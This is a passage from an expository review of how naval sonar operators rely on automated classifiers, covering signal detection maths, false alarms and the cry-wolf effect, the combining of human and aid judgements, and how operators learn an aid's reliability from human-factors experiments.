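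Raising the threshold further would make a larger share of the alerts correct, but the aid would also miss more submarines. If the bell-curve assumption holds, an aid with a d′ of 2 would have to miss about four submarines in five for half of its alerts to be correct. To find 90% of the submarines with half of its alerts correct, an aid would need a d′ of about 3.6. Better sensors and classifiers can help raise d′, which does not depend on the threshold.

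Overall accuracy is a poor guide when submarines are rare. In the submarine example, an aid that never gave an alert would be 99% accurate, while the two settings are 88% and 76% accurate. Both settings were 83% accurate in the mine experiment.

Real warning systems can have very low PPVs. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 alerts issued over 11 months by a system in West Africa that warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close together. Experts judged 313 of the alerts false. Technical faults contributed, so the rarity of real events was not the only cause.

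An alert with a PPV of 6% is still informative, because it raises the chance that the contact is a submarine from 1% to 6%. If the aid does not flag a contact, the chance falls to about 0.25%. The operator should therefore look at flagged contacts first and expect most of them to be harmless. An operator who dismissed every alert would be right 94% of the time but would miss all 78 submarines that the aid had found.

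Rarity can also make people less likely to notice a target on their own, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets. Experiments like Knocton's, in which half the images contain a target, cannot show how much this effect would change an operator's response to a flag.

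### Acting on alerts and relaxing in between

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways an operator can use an aid. One is to act on its alerts, which researchers call compliance, and the other is to turn to other work while it is silent. Many papers call the second "reliance", but "reliance on silence" is clearer because reliance can also mean any use of the aid's advice. In principle, compliance should depend only on how often alerts are right, and reliance on silence only on how often silence is right, which is the negative predictive value (NPV).

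People do not keep compliance and reliance neatly apart. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key at each failure, when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no aid, one had an aid that was always right, and two had aids that were right on 60% of trials. One of these less accurate aids gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a failure. The other missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

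The students with the miss-prone aid behaved much as theory predicts. They responded to its alerts in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as the group with the perfect aid, because an alert always meant a real failure. They also watched the gauge closely when the aid was silent, and went along with its silence on only 5% of its misses.

The other aid never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert, but they seem to have kept checking it. Their joystick control was clearly worse than that of the group with the perfect aid, even on trials with no failure and no alert. They also took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alerts. They eventually agreed with 93% of these, so they were probably double-checking the alerts rather than ignoring them. False alarms had damaged both reliance on silence and compliance with alerts, while misses had damaged only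 reliance. On the gauge task, the students with this aid did worse than those with no aid, with a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03.

Both of these aids made only one kind of mistake, which is unrealistic. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested aids that made both kinds. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each grid, they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". For two groups, the red cue was right 90% of the time and the green cue either 75% or 95%. For the other two, the green cue was right 90% of the time and the red cue either 75% or 95%. The researchers measured how far each cue shifted a student's response bias from its level without cues.

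Making the green cue less accurate did not noticeably reduce compliance with the red one. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, the students stopped relying on the green cue, although it was still right 90% of the time. Both cues were equally visible and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so even if people notice false alarms more easily than misses, that does not fully explain the result. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so any doubt about the aid makes them check for themselves.

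If sonar operators react in the same way, a low threshold could keep them from using the most useful thing about the aid in the submarine example, which is that when it gives no alert, it is right more than 99% of the time. An operator could use that to decide which beams to leave until later, but one who is put off by alerts that are right only 6% of the time may go on searching every beam as carefully as before. This is only a possibility, because a task with blurred digits and a PPV of 75% is very different from using a ship's sonar. A busy operator might instead look only at what the aid had flagged, as McFadden feared.

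### Crying wolf

People who have heard many false alarms may respond more slowly to the next alert or ignore it, even if it is true. Researchers call this drop in compliance the cry-wolf effect and usually attribute it to a loss of trust.

There is good evidence that professionals ignore alarms when many of them are false. In a simulated X-ray task, 122 airport security screeners worked with aids that flagged possible explosives. When an aid had a false-alarm rate of 20% and 30% of its alarms were true, the screeners ignored about half of the true ones. Hospitals have had similar trouble with devices that monitor patients' vital signs. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that looked at alerts, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects. Staff overwhelmed by false or useless alerts sometimes ignored them or deliberately switched the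 alarms off.

But frequent false alarms do not always have this effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities, of which 47% were false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore the true ones or respond to them late. They had often dealt with the problem before the alert came, since they were already following the aircraft. In driving simulators, several studies found that false alarms reduced drivers' compliance with collision warnings, but others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates, according to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*

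Two studies also give reason to doubt the explanation in terms of trust. Knocton and colleagues found no effect of the false-alarm rate on trust, and neither did a 2023 experiment at the same university. In the 2023 experiment, fifty psychology students, none of them sonar operators, looked for mines in 340 sonar images with advice from both an aid and a human adviser. For each image they gave a first impression, saw both pieces of advice and then gave a final answer. The human adviser, a member of the research team, gave scripted answers that were right 73% of the time. The aid was right about 70% of the time. For one group it gave false alarms on 25% of trials and missed mines on 5.6%, and for the other group these figures were reversed.

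Trust in the aid fell by about the same amount in both groups as the session went on. But students whose aid gave few false alarms trusted the human adviser more, and they were the only group to grow more confident in their own ability. This may be because their aid missed more mines. A student who spotted an object that the aid had not flagged, or saw the adviser point one out, may have credited themselves or the adviser without trusting the aid any less for missing it.

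The experiment had about 25 students in each group, too few to reliably detect a small effect on trust. The students received no feedback after the initial practice, so they may not have known which alerts were false. The researchers also told them that the aid compared objects with a database of mine features, which may have made its mistakes seem reasonable. The published results cover what the students said about the aid in questionnaires, not how often they followed it, so the cry-wolf effect could have influenced their decisions without appearing in their answers.

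Sonar operators cannot always tell whether an alert was false, whereas air traffic controllers can usually see both aircraft and work out whether they will come too close. A sonar operator who checks a flagged contact may find a trawler, in which case the alert was plainly false, or may find nothing recognisable. In the second case, the alert may be false, or it may come from a submarine too quiet for the operator to pick out. This difference from air traffic control probably matters, because operators who count all such alerts as false will underrate the aid, especially on the faint contacts for which they need it most.

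## How operators combine their own judgement with the aid's advice

An operator who checks a flagged contact has both the aid's advice and their own judgement. The operator and the aid will not always be wrong about the same contacts, so together they should be able to outperform either one alone. But in experiments, people have gained much less from a good aid than they could have, and have sometimes done worse than if they had always followed its advice.

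### The best possible combination

Suppose an operator and an aid each form an impression of how strongly a sound suggests a submarine, and the aid shows the operator the strength of its impression. The operator's best policy is to average the two, weighting each by its sensitivity (d′). If the impressions are independent, the sensitivity of the pair is

d′(pair) = √[d′(operator)² + d′(aid)²].

An operator with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2.0 would together reach a d′ of √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5. If half the contacts were targets and neither was biased towards "yes" or "no", the operator would be right 77% of the time alone, the aid 84% and the pair 89%. The weights don't have to be exact, since equal weights would still give the pair a d′ of (1.5 + 2.0)/√2, or 2.47.

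An aid that says only "yes" or "no" gives the operator less to work with. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best that a person can do with such an aid, and found that this formula comes close:

d′(pair) ≈ √[d′(operator)² + d′(aid)² − 0.3 × d′(operator) × d′(aid)].

The pair in the example would reach a d′ of 2.3 instead of 2.5. The gain is largest when the operator and the aid are about equally good. An operator with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2 reach only 2.06 together, so the operator adds almost nothing.

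An operator gets the most out of a yes/no aid by requiring less evidence after an alert and more when there is none. Suppose one contact in 100 is a submarine, a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the operator uses the higher-threshold aid from the submarine example. By Meyer and Kuchar's formulas, the operator should report a flagged contact unless a harmless contact is at least six and a half times as likely as a submarine to make such a sound. The operator should report an unflagged contact only if a submarine is at least four times as likely to make the sound. The evidence needed is therefore about 26 times as strong without a flag as with one. If submarines become more common or misses more serious, the operator needs less evidence in both cases, but the factor of 26 doesn't change because it depends only on the aid's hit and false-alarm rates.

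### When the operator and the aid hear the same noise

These calculations assume that the operator's errors are unrelated to the aid's, which is doubtful in sonar because both usually work from the same hydrophones. Rain or a passing ship may mask a faint tonal for both of them. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) allowed for this in an early model in which a person and an automatic monitor watch partly correlated noisy channels.

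If r is the correlation between the random errors in the two impressions, the ideal becomes

d′(pair) = √{[d′(operator)² + d′(aid)² − 2r × d′(operator) × d′(aid)] / (1 − r²)}.

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the pair's sensitivity from 2.5 to 2.1. A correlation of 0.75 reduces it to 2.0, the same as the aid's alone, so the operator's opinion adds nothing. In such conditions, an operator who agrees with the aid has not really confirmed its answer.

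The correlation is probably lower when the operator uses information that the aid lacks. A classifier may judge only a few seconds of sound at a time, while an operator can follow a trace for several minutes and consider which ships should be nearby. Nobody has published the correlation for trained operators and a naval classifier, so the possible gain for a real pair is unknown.

Meyer and Kuchar also assume that an alert does not change how well the person perceives the evidence. This assumption fails when an operator fully analyses flagged contacts but only glances at the others. The aid may then help more than the formula predicts with flagged contacts, and do harm with unflagged ones.

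### How far people fall short with a good aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how close people come to the ideal way of combining their own judgement with an aid's advice. They ran three experiments with a total of 113 adults, recruited at an Australian university. Participants had to say whether blue or orange dots held a slight majority in a square of randomly scattered dots. After practice, everyone judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time (a d′ of 3). The researchers told participants the 93% figure, and participants saw after each image whether they had been right. In two of the experiments the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, but this did not detectably improve performance.

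With the aid, participants' accuracy rose from about 84% to 90%. They would have scored about 93% by copying its answer every time.

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven strategies for combining the two opinions. For each strategy, they predicted the pair's sensitivity from the participant's unaided sensitivity and the aid's. The table shows how far the average prediction was above or below what participants achieved. "Yes" means orange.

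| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Average the two impressions, weighted by sensitivity | +1.00 |
| Average the two impressions with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Demand less evidence after the aid's "yes" and more after its "no", by the ideal amounts | +0.69 |
| Answer "yes" if either partner does | +0.46 |
| Leave every decision to the more sensitive partner | +0.29 |
| Side with the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
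| Toss a coin in every disagreement | −0.27 |

Participants did better than coin-tossers but clearly worse than the first five strategies. Their sensitivity was closest to that of someone who sides with the aid in 93% of disagreements, but they do not seem to have used this strategy, because the aid's answer influenced them much less than the strategy would require. They adjusted how much evidence they required in the right direction, but only by about half the ideal amount.

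Two explanations fitted the data about equally well. One is that participants adjusted their thresholds too little. The other is that each participant deferred to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, which varied greatly from person to person. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first because it describes a consistent habit, which other experiments have also found. In sonar, operators who adjust their thresholds too little will still tend to follow the aid on faint contacts, where their own evidence is weak, and overrule it on clear ones, whereas operators who defer at a fixed rate will overrule it just as often on faint contacts as on clear ones. An experiment that varied signal strength could distinguish the two explanations.

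Judging coloured dots is very different from reading a LOFARgram, and the participants had no expertise to defend, but the shortfall also occurs in other tasks. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people comparing faces with an aid also came closest to the least efficient strategies, and the paper lists similar results from visual search, target detection and numerical tasks. Knocton's students, who looked for mines in sonar images, also scored slightly below their aid.

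### Why ignoring a poor aid costs so little

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, repeated the dot task with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved people's performance, but people fell far short of the ideal with them and came close to it with the 60% aid.

This is because a poor aid can add little to the operator's accuracy. Suppose half the contacts are targets, and an operator with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time alone. *Online Supplement 1*, which accompanies a later study of the same problem, gives formulas for the best possible use of a yes/no aid. The results below come from applying these formulas to the three levels of reliability.

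| Aid is right | Operator ignores the aid | Operator uses it ideally | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 85% | 0.5 points |
| 85% | 84% | 91% | 6.5 points |
| 96% | 84% | 97% | 12.5 points |

As Bartlett (2018) explains in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, the less useful an aid is, the closer the best strategy comes to ignoring it. Someone who pays too little attention to every aid will therefore look almost ideal with a poor one, so this result is weak evidence that they have judged the aid's reliability correctly.

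Over-reliance has the opposite pattern. If the same operator always obeyed the 60% aid, accuracy would fall from 84% to 60%, but always obeying the 96% aid would raise it to 96%. Meyer and Kuchar concluded from earlier experiments that people tend to give good aids too little weight and worthless ones too much.

The later study, *Leaving money on the table* (2026), tested 127 adults on a signal detection task and varied both the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. People fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. If sonar operators behave the same way, they will lose the most benefit from the aid when contacts are faint.

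People in these experiments judged one image at a time and had nothing else to do, so the results may not apply to busy operators. McFadden's tracking experiment showed that busy people may rely on even a mediocre aid. An operator might therefore underweight the aid only when there is time to study a single contact.

### Advice as evidence and advice as a trigger

Researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a person weighed the aid's advice against the display or simply acted on it. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two by modelling both people's choices and how long they took to make them. Participants did an air traffic conflict detection task, judging whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other.

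Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues explain such a model in an earlier experiment, *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. The model treats a decision as a race between two running totals of evidence, one for "conflict" and one for "no conflict". The person gives the answer whose total reaches its threshold first. What the person sees on the display raises one total and holds back the other.

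Advice can affect the race in two ways. If the aid's advice is "conflict", it can slow the growth of the "no conflict" total, so the person needs more evidence to disagree but still cannot answer without taking in something from the display. The advice can instead add directly to the "conflict" total. If it adds enough, it can trigger that answer before the person has looked properly at the aircraft.

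The earlier experiment had 24 participants, students and members of the public, who made 2,400 decisions each. They had up to eight seconds per decision and worked half the time with an aid that was 90% accurate. Accepting wrong advice carried a much larger penalty than rejecting correct advice. The aid influenced decisions mostly by slowing answers that went against its advice. People who correctly overruled it took about 2.5 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for matching decisions without the aid, so wrong advice slowed them even when it did not mislead them.

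In the 2022 experiment, the aids were right 75% or 95% of the time. Participants mainly treated the 75% aid as an adviser, but accumulated evidence directly from the advice of the 95% aid. The better aid therefore had a more independent influence on their decisions. Those who took more evidence directly from the advice also reported more trust in the aid, which suggests one way in which trust turns into reliance. (The earlier experiment, which was smaller, found no significant link between trust and the aid's effects on performance.)

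A very reliable aid may change how operators decide, as well as how often they agree with it. This is the possibility most relevant to sonar, because an operator who has learned to act directly on a classifier's labels in familiar waters may keep doing so for a while where the classifier is much worse. The experiments also suggest a practical way to check whether operators are still weighing the label against the sound. They probably are if they take longer to reject wrong labels than to classify similar contacts without help.

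The timings do not carry over to sonar. Strickland and colleagues consider their task representative of work with moving objects on displays, including maritime surveillance, but nobody had to search for the two aircraft. A sonar operator takes much longer to analyse a contact, and listens to it as well. A model built for choices of about two seconds may not describe such deliberate work. It also cannot describe what happens to a beam that the operator never examines because the aid has not flagged it.

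### Measuring reliance with two rates

A trial of a sonar aid needs a simpler measure that does not require a model of how the operator thinks. Evaluators can calculate the share of correct advice that the operator accepts and, separately, the share of incorrect advice that the operator rejects. Under-reliance lowers the first rate, and over-reliance lowers the second. These two rates are better than the usual measure, how often the operator agrees with the aid, because that measure counts agreement with correct and incorrect advice alike.

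Suppose an aid gives advice on 100 two-way choices and is right on 80 of them.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct (80) | 72 | 8 |
| Advice is incorrect (20) | 12 | 8 |

The aid alone gets 80 of 100 two-way choices right. The operator accepts 90% of its correct advice and rejects 40% of its incorrect advice. Rejecting a wrong answer in a two-way choice always gives the right one, so the pair gets 72 + 8 = 80 choices right, the same as the aid alone. The operator corrects eight of the aid's errors but rejects eight of its correct answers. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) describes the central promise of keeping a person involved as the ability to complement the AI, which this operator has not done.

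In general, if R is the aid's reliability, a the share of correct advice accepted and b the share of incorrect advice rejected,

accuracy of the pair = R × a + (1 − R) × b.

The more accurate the aid, the better an operator must be at telling right advice from wrong to improve on it. With an aid that is right 95 times in 100, an operator who still rejects 40% of wrong advice corrects only two decisions. If the operator also rejected more than two of the 95 correct answers, the operator and aid together would do worse than the aid alone.

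In the earlier experiment by Strickland and colleagues, participants accepted 94% of the aid's correct advice and rejected 73% of its incorrect advice. With the aid, they were right about 92% of the time, slightly better than the aid's 90%. Without advice, people were right on 89% of matching trials, so the advice raised their accuracy by 5 points when it was correct and lowered it by 16 when it was wrong. Measuring these effects requires an unaided baseline, because people who "accept" correct advice would often have given that answer anyway.

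Designers also should not expect both rates to approach 100%. In the earlier example, the operator has a d′ of 1.5, the yes/no aid has a d′ of 2.0, and half the cases contain targets. If the operator used the aid as well as possible, they would accept about 97% of its correct advice but reject only about 36% of its wrong advice, because their own evidence would seldom be strong enough to justify overruling a more accurate aid. An operator who tried harder to catch the aid's mistakes would also reject more of its correct advice, and the pair would make more errors overall.

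This method needs some changes for sonar trials. A contact can be any one of many classes, so an operator may rightly reject "trawler" and then wrongly choose "merchant ship". Testers should therefore count how many rejections lead to the correct label. They should also calculate the rates separately for submarines and harmless contacts, because harmless contacts greatly outnumber submarines and would dominate a combined rate. Testers also need to know what each contact really was, so they mostly have to use recordings of known vessels.

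## How operators learn how reliable an aid is

A briefing or test report may give an operator a first estimate of how reliable an aid is. After that, the operator learns mostly by seeing the aid's labels and finding out which were right. Psychologists can describe this learning fairly well when people find out after every case whether the aid was right, but sonar operators often never find out.

### Learning from surprise

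The simplest description is an error-correction formula called the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The part in brackets is the surprise, and the learning rate is the fraction of the surprise that goes into the new estimate.

Suppose an operator puts the aid's reliability at 90% and then sees it make an error. The surprise is 0 − 0.90 = −0.90. With a slow learning rate of 0.03, the estimate falls by 2.7 percentage points, to 87.3%. With a fast rate of 0.35, it falls by 31.5 points, to 58.5%. If the aid had been right, the surprise would have been 0.10, and the estimate would have risen to 90.3% or 93.5%. One error therefore moves a 90% estimate nine times as far as one success, whatever the learning rate. An aid that is 90% reliable averages nine successes for each error, so the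 estimate stays roughly level in the long run.

If the aid's reliability suddenly changes, someone learning at the fast rate gets halfway to the new figure in about two cases, while someone learning at the slow rate needs about 23. But the fast learner also reacts to chance runs of errors. If reliability stays at 90%, the fast learner's estimate is typically off by about 14 percentage points and the slow learner's by about 4.

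Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, found evidence that people use both rates. In their model, a person keeps both a slow and a fast estimate and normally relies on the slow one. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the aid has probably changed, so the person relies on the fast one. The rates above are the averages for one group of participants, whose average threshold was 31 points. The table follows an imaginary person with these values.

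| Event | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Estimate the person uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| Aid is wrong | 87.3% | 58.5% | 28.8 | 87.3% |
| Aid is wrong again | 84.7% | 38.0% | 46.7 | 38.0% |
| Aid is right | 85.1% | 59.7% | 25.4 | 85.1% |

The first error barely changes the estimate, the second makes it fall sharply, and one correct label restores it. Real people's answers are noisier than this, and their thresholds vary. With a threshold of 25 points, for example, a person's estimate would drop to 58.5% after the first error.

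### Three experiments with a simulated maritime display

The data came from three earlier experiments by the same research group, with 260 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia. Strickland's team excluded 20 who did not seem to engage with the reliability questions, leaving 240.

Contacts appeared as small white circles on a map of the sea. The student used written rules to classify each one as one of six types, such as a cargo vessel, and rated their confidence in the answer. They then accepted or rejected the classification given by the aid, whose reliability changed without warning. After seeing the correct answer on the next screen, the student estimated how likely the aid was to be right about the next contact.

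| Experiment | The aid's reliability |
|---|---|
| First | 90% or 60% for 40 contacts, then 75% for 80 |
| Second | 95% and 55% in turn, switching every 40 contacts, or 75% throughout |
| Third | 90% for 40 contacts, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

Strickland and colleagues compared eight models of how the students arrived at their estimates. The model with both a fast and a slow learning process fitted best in seven of the eight groups, and the result in the eighth depended heavily on one unusual participant. A model that gave every past case equal weight fitted poorly, because the students' estimates changed a lot in response to the aid's latest performance. Reacting strongly to recent performance makes sense if reliability can change suddenly, for example because an enemy has started to interfere with the aid.

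The students did not all learn in the same way. For 83% of them, one model fit clearly better than the others. Among these students, the best model was the delta rule, with one rate or two, for between 26% and 61%, depending on the group. In the group whose aid's reliability dipped only to 70%, 47% were best described as not learning at all. The delta rule therefore describes a group well but is a poor guide to what a particular operator will think after a particular error.

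The task also made learning easier than it would be on a ship. The students had no other tasks, and Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy people may stop updating their estimates of an aid's reliability for a while. The aid's errors were also unrelated to the type of vessel, so the students needed only one estimate. Hashemi and colleagues found that a real classifier's errors cluster by ship, and the errors probably cluster by sea conditions too. An operator would need separate estimates for, say, tankers near the coast and trawlers in deep water, with far fewer cases to learn each one from.

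### What people believed and what they accepted

The second and third of these experiments come from *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), which also measured how often the students accepted the aid's advice. The students' estimates of the aid's reliability moved towards the true value but lagged behind it. Students who had experienced a spell of poor reliability gave lower estimates even after the aid became reliable again.

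Students were more likely to accept advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classifications. After a period of low reliability, how often they accepted the aid's advice matched their beliefs about it less closely.

Operators' comparison of the aid with their own skill could explain part of this. Suppose two operators both lower their estimate of the aid's accuracy from 90% to 70%. One expects to be right 60% of the time without help, so should keep relying on the aid. The other expects to be right 80% of the time, so should start overruling it. This example is only an inference from the students' results, but it suggests that researchers should ask operators how accurate they think they are, as well as how reliable they think the aid is.

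Other studies also link people's use of an aid to their confidence in themselves. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real-world automation system, reviews earlier research in which people running a simulated pasteurisation plant worked by hand when they trusted themselves more than the automation. They used the automation, even though it was unreliable, when faults made the plant too hard to manage by hand. In a lie-detection task, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people who thought they were better than the AI departed further from its predictions. The correlation was moderate (0.34) and does not show which caused which.

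### Who kept using the automatic tracker

The 1998 tracking experiments by McFadden and colleagues let people choose when to use automation. The first experiment had only eight participants, but five were military personnel. Participants had up to eight targets to follow, and a window showed how well they and the tracker had done over the last ten updates. They knew that the tracker would be useless on some runs and very good on others, but not which. When it worked, it could correctly follow 53%, 70% or 78% of the targets, depending on the run.

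The eight participants used the tracker more when it was more reliable, but four were light users and four were heavy users. Light users gave the tracker most of their targets at the start of a run and took more of them back as the run went on, which is consistent with learning from its failures. Heavy users kept giving it targets that it could not hold. On the runs with a useless tracker, light users followed about 20% more targets than heavy users, so they needed less help. McFadden and colleagues suggest that participants' confidence in their own ability explains the difference, but they measured only ability.

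The heavy users also left more errors uncorrected. The tracker sometimes attached a signal to the wrong target, usually when two targets passed close to each other. In the scenario with the most such encounters, and with the tracker at its most reliable, heavy users left this kind of error uncorrected on 10.9% of targets, compared with 2.3% for light users. The feedback window was available throughout, and participants usually had time to check. People can only learn from errors they notice, so someone who relies heavily on an aid may see less of the evidence that would make them more careful.

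In the second experiment, 20 people, two of them military, spent two days with a tracker that could follow 89% of targets and two days with one that could follow 60%, in either order. They had no feedback window during the tests. Seventeen used both trackers about equally. Two who started with the better tracker cut their use by at least half after switching to the worse one, and one who started with the worse tracker used the better one more. On average, participants used the better tracker for 92% of targets and the worse one for 81%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

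The other 17 may still have learned which tracker was worse, but they had little reason to stop using it because they could take back any target it lost. An operator who accepts a wrong label on a submarine may not get a chance to correct it.

### When nobody finds out what the contact was

Under the delta rule, operators update their estimate of an aid's reliability by comparing each outcome with what they expected. If a contact fades before anyone identifies it, they have no outcome to compare, so their estimate should stay the same.

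Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn how reliable an assistant is with and without being told the correct answers. Participants answered questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for a wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the good assistant 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the good one 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, so they had not learned to tell them apart. In a further experiment, some participants saw only the assistant's answer, which is closer to a classifier's label, and a good record again made a difference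 only with feedback.

These were general-knowledge and reasoning questions, and five conversations give little time to learn how reliable an aid is. Sonar operators have expertise to draw on, and they do sometimes learn what a contact was. A ship may come into view, broadcast its identity or appear in another sensor's records. Trainers can also use recordings of known vessels and tell operators the correct answer.

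The contacts that operators eventually identify are probably not typical, because loud surface ships are surely easier to identify afterwards than quiet submarines. Suppose, using invented figures, that an aid correctly labels 90% of 70 loud contacts and 50% of 30 faint ones, or 78% overall. If the crew later identifies 60 of the loud contacts but only four of the faint ones, they will see about 56 correct labels out of 64, or 88%. They will think the aid is more reliable than it is, and will be most mistaken about the faint contacts, where they most need help.

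A second bias comes from the operator's own choices. Operators look more closely at contacts the aid flags, so they will catch some false alarms. They look less closely at a contact the aid has dismissed as a trawler, so most misses go unnoticed. An operator could conclude that the aid often raises false alarms and never misses a submarine, even if it misses many. This too is an inference from how operators work, not an experimental finding.

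### Agreement with one's own view

Without outcomes, the most obvious test of an aid is whether it agrees with the operator. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain what this test can reveal. Suppose there are two possible answers, the operator is right with probability a, the aid is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

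agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

An operator who is 70% accurate will agree with a 90% accurate aid on 66% of contacts and with a 60% accurate aid on 54%. The aids differ by 30 points in accuracy but only 12 points in agreement, so the operator would need many contacts to notice the difference. If the operator is only guessing, the agreement rate is 50% however accurate the aid is.

The test works better on contacts the operator feels sure about. If the operator is right about 95% of those, the two agreement rates are 86% and 59%. Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people use their confidence this way, counting disagreement heavily against an adviser when they are sure of themselves and only slightly when they are not. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes held more dots, with advice from four recorded voices that differed in accuracy and in how well their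 stated confidence matched their accuracy. The volunteers could tell the better advisers from the worse even without feedback. Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* reports three experiments in which agreement on cases people felt sure about likewise affected how far they relied on a machine-learning model.

The formula may also explain why the volunteers judging dots managed without feedback when those in the AI-assistant study did not. The dot task was adjusted so that each person was right about 71% of the time. The questions Jones and colleagues used were much harder. Another group of students got only 47% right, no better than guessing, so participants could have learned almost nothing about the assistant from whether it agreed with them.

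Sonar operators can test an aid against their own judgement on clear contacts, but they have little to test it against on faint ones. If they assume the aid is as reliable on faint contacts as on clear ones, they may rely on it far too much.

People who judge an adviser by agreement will also overrate it if it tends to be wrong in the same cases as they are, and Pescetelli and Yeung found that people without feedback made this mistake. If an operator and a classifier on the same hydrophones both mistake a submarine's distorted tonal for a fishing boat's generator, the operator will count their agreement in the aid's favour. The operator would rate the aid lower if it had correctly labelled the contact a submarine.

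### Colleagues and reputation

A colleague's opinion is more useful if the colleague formed it separately, ideally from a different sensor. Such independent opinions may be rare in a control room. If three people have already seen the label "trawler" on the screen, their agreement partly reflects the aid's influence. They may also share habits from the same training.

Operators may also give too little weight to a colleague's doubts. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, so the result may not hold for a respected shipmate.

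The aid's reputation matters most at the start, because it sets the operator's first estimate of the aid's reliability, which experience later corrects. At a learning rate of 0.03, that first estimate still makes up 74% of the current one after ten known outcomes and 22% after 50. So an operator who rarely learns what contacts were could keep believing an inflated test report for a long time.

*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) tested how misstating an aid's accuracy affected people trying to spot computer-generated faces. People agreed more with an aid that was 60% accurate when they were told it was 90% accurate. But they agreed more with an aid that was 90% accurate, even when told it was 60% accurate, so the stated accuracy did not completely override what they saw for themselves.

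People also bring expectations about AI in general. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected AI to do better than humans. With regular feedback, they revised their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets of problems and slowly after that, but at the end they still rated the AI above equally accurate people. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which people underestimated imperfect automation, possibly because they had expected it to be flawless and were shocked by its errors. Operators who expect too much of an aid can therefore rely on it too much before they see it fail and too little afterwards.

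### After the aid has been retrained

Experience with an aid helps an operator judge it only if the aid's future performance resembles its past. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) points out that accuracy measured on one set of data is an unreliable guide to how a model will perform on data of a different kind. Retraining during a mission, which SensorMAX allows, adds another difficulty because it changes the model itself. What follows is inference, since the experiments above changed an aid's reliability but did not retrain a real classifier.

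Suppose an operator has correctly learned that an aid is right for 90% of fishing boats, and an update lowers this to 60%. At the slow learning rate, the operator's estimate will still average about 82% after ten more fishing boats have been identified. If the crew identifies only one in ten, the operator would have to encounter about 100 fishing boats to get that far. The fast process would react sooner, but it also depends on the few boats that are identified.

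An update that improves the aid can cause the opposite problem. The students in the experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues continued to underrate the aid after its reliability had recovered. Operators who watched an old version fail may reject correct labels from its replacement.

Retraining can also make a classifier more reliable on one kind of contact and less reliable on another. An update that trains it to recognize a new submarine might also make it misclassify some trawlers as that submarine. The operator's experience of how reliable the classifier is might then still be accurate for merchant ships but misleading for trawlers. An operator who knew only that an update had taken place would have reason to be cautious, but would not know which of the old lessons to discard.

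## What confidence displays do to reliance

An operator who knows that an aid is right 80% of the time still does not know which of its labels are wrong. Designers therefore often add a confidence score to each label, such as "cargo ship, 92%". In principle, the operator can then accept high-scoring labels quickly and spend more time on the doubtful ones. In experiments, people respond to such scores, but their decisions have not always become more accurate.

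### When 90% means 90%

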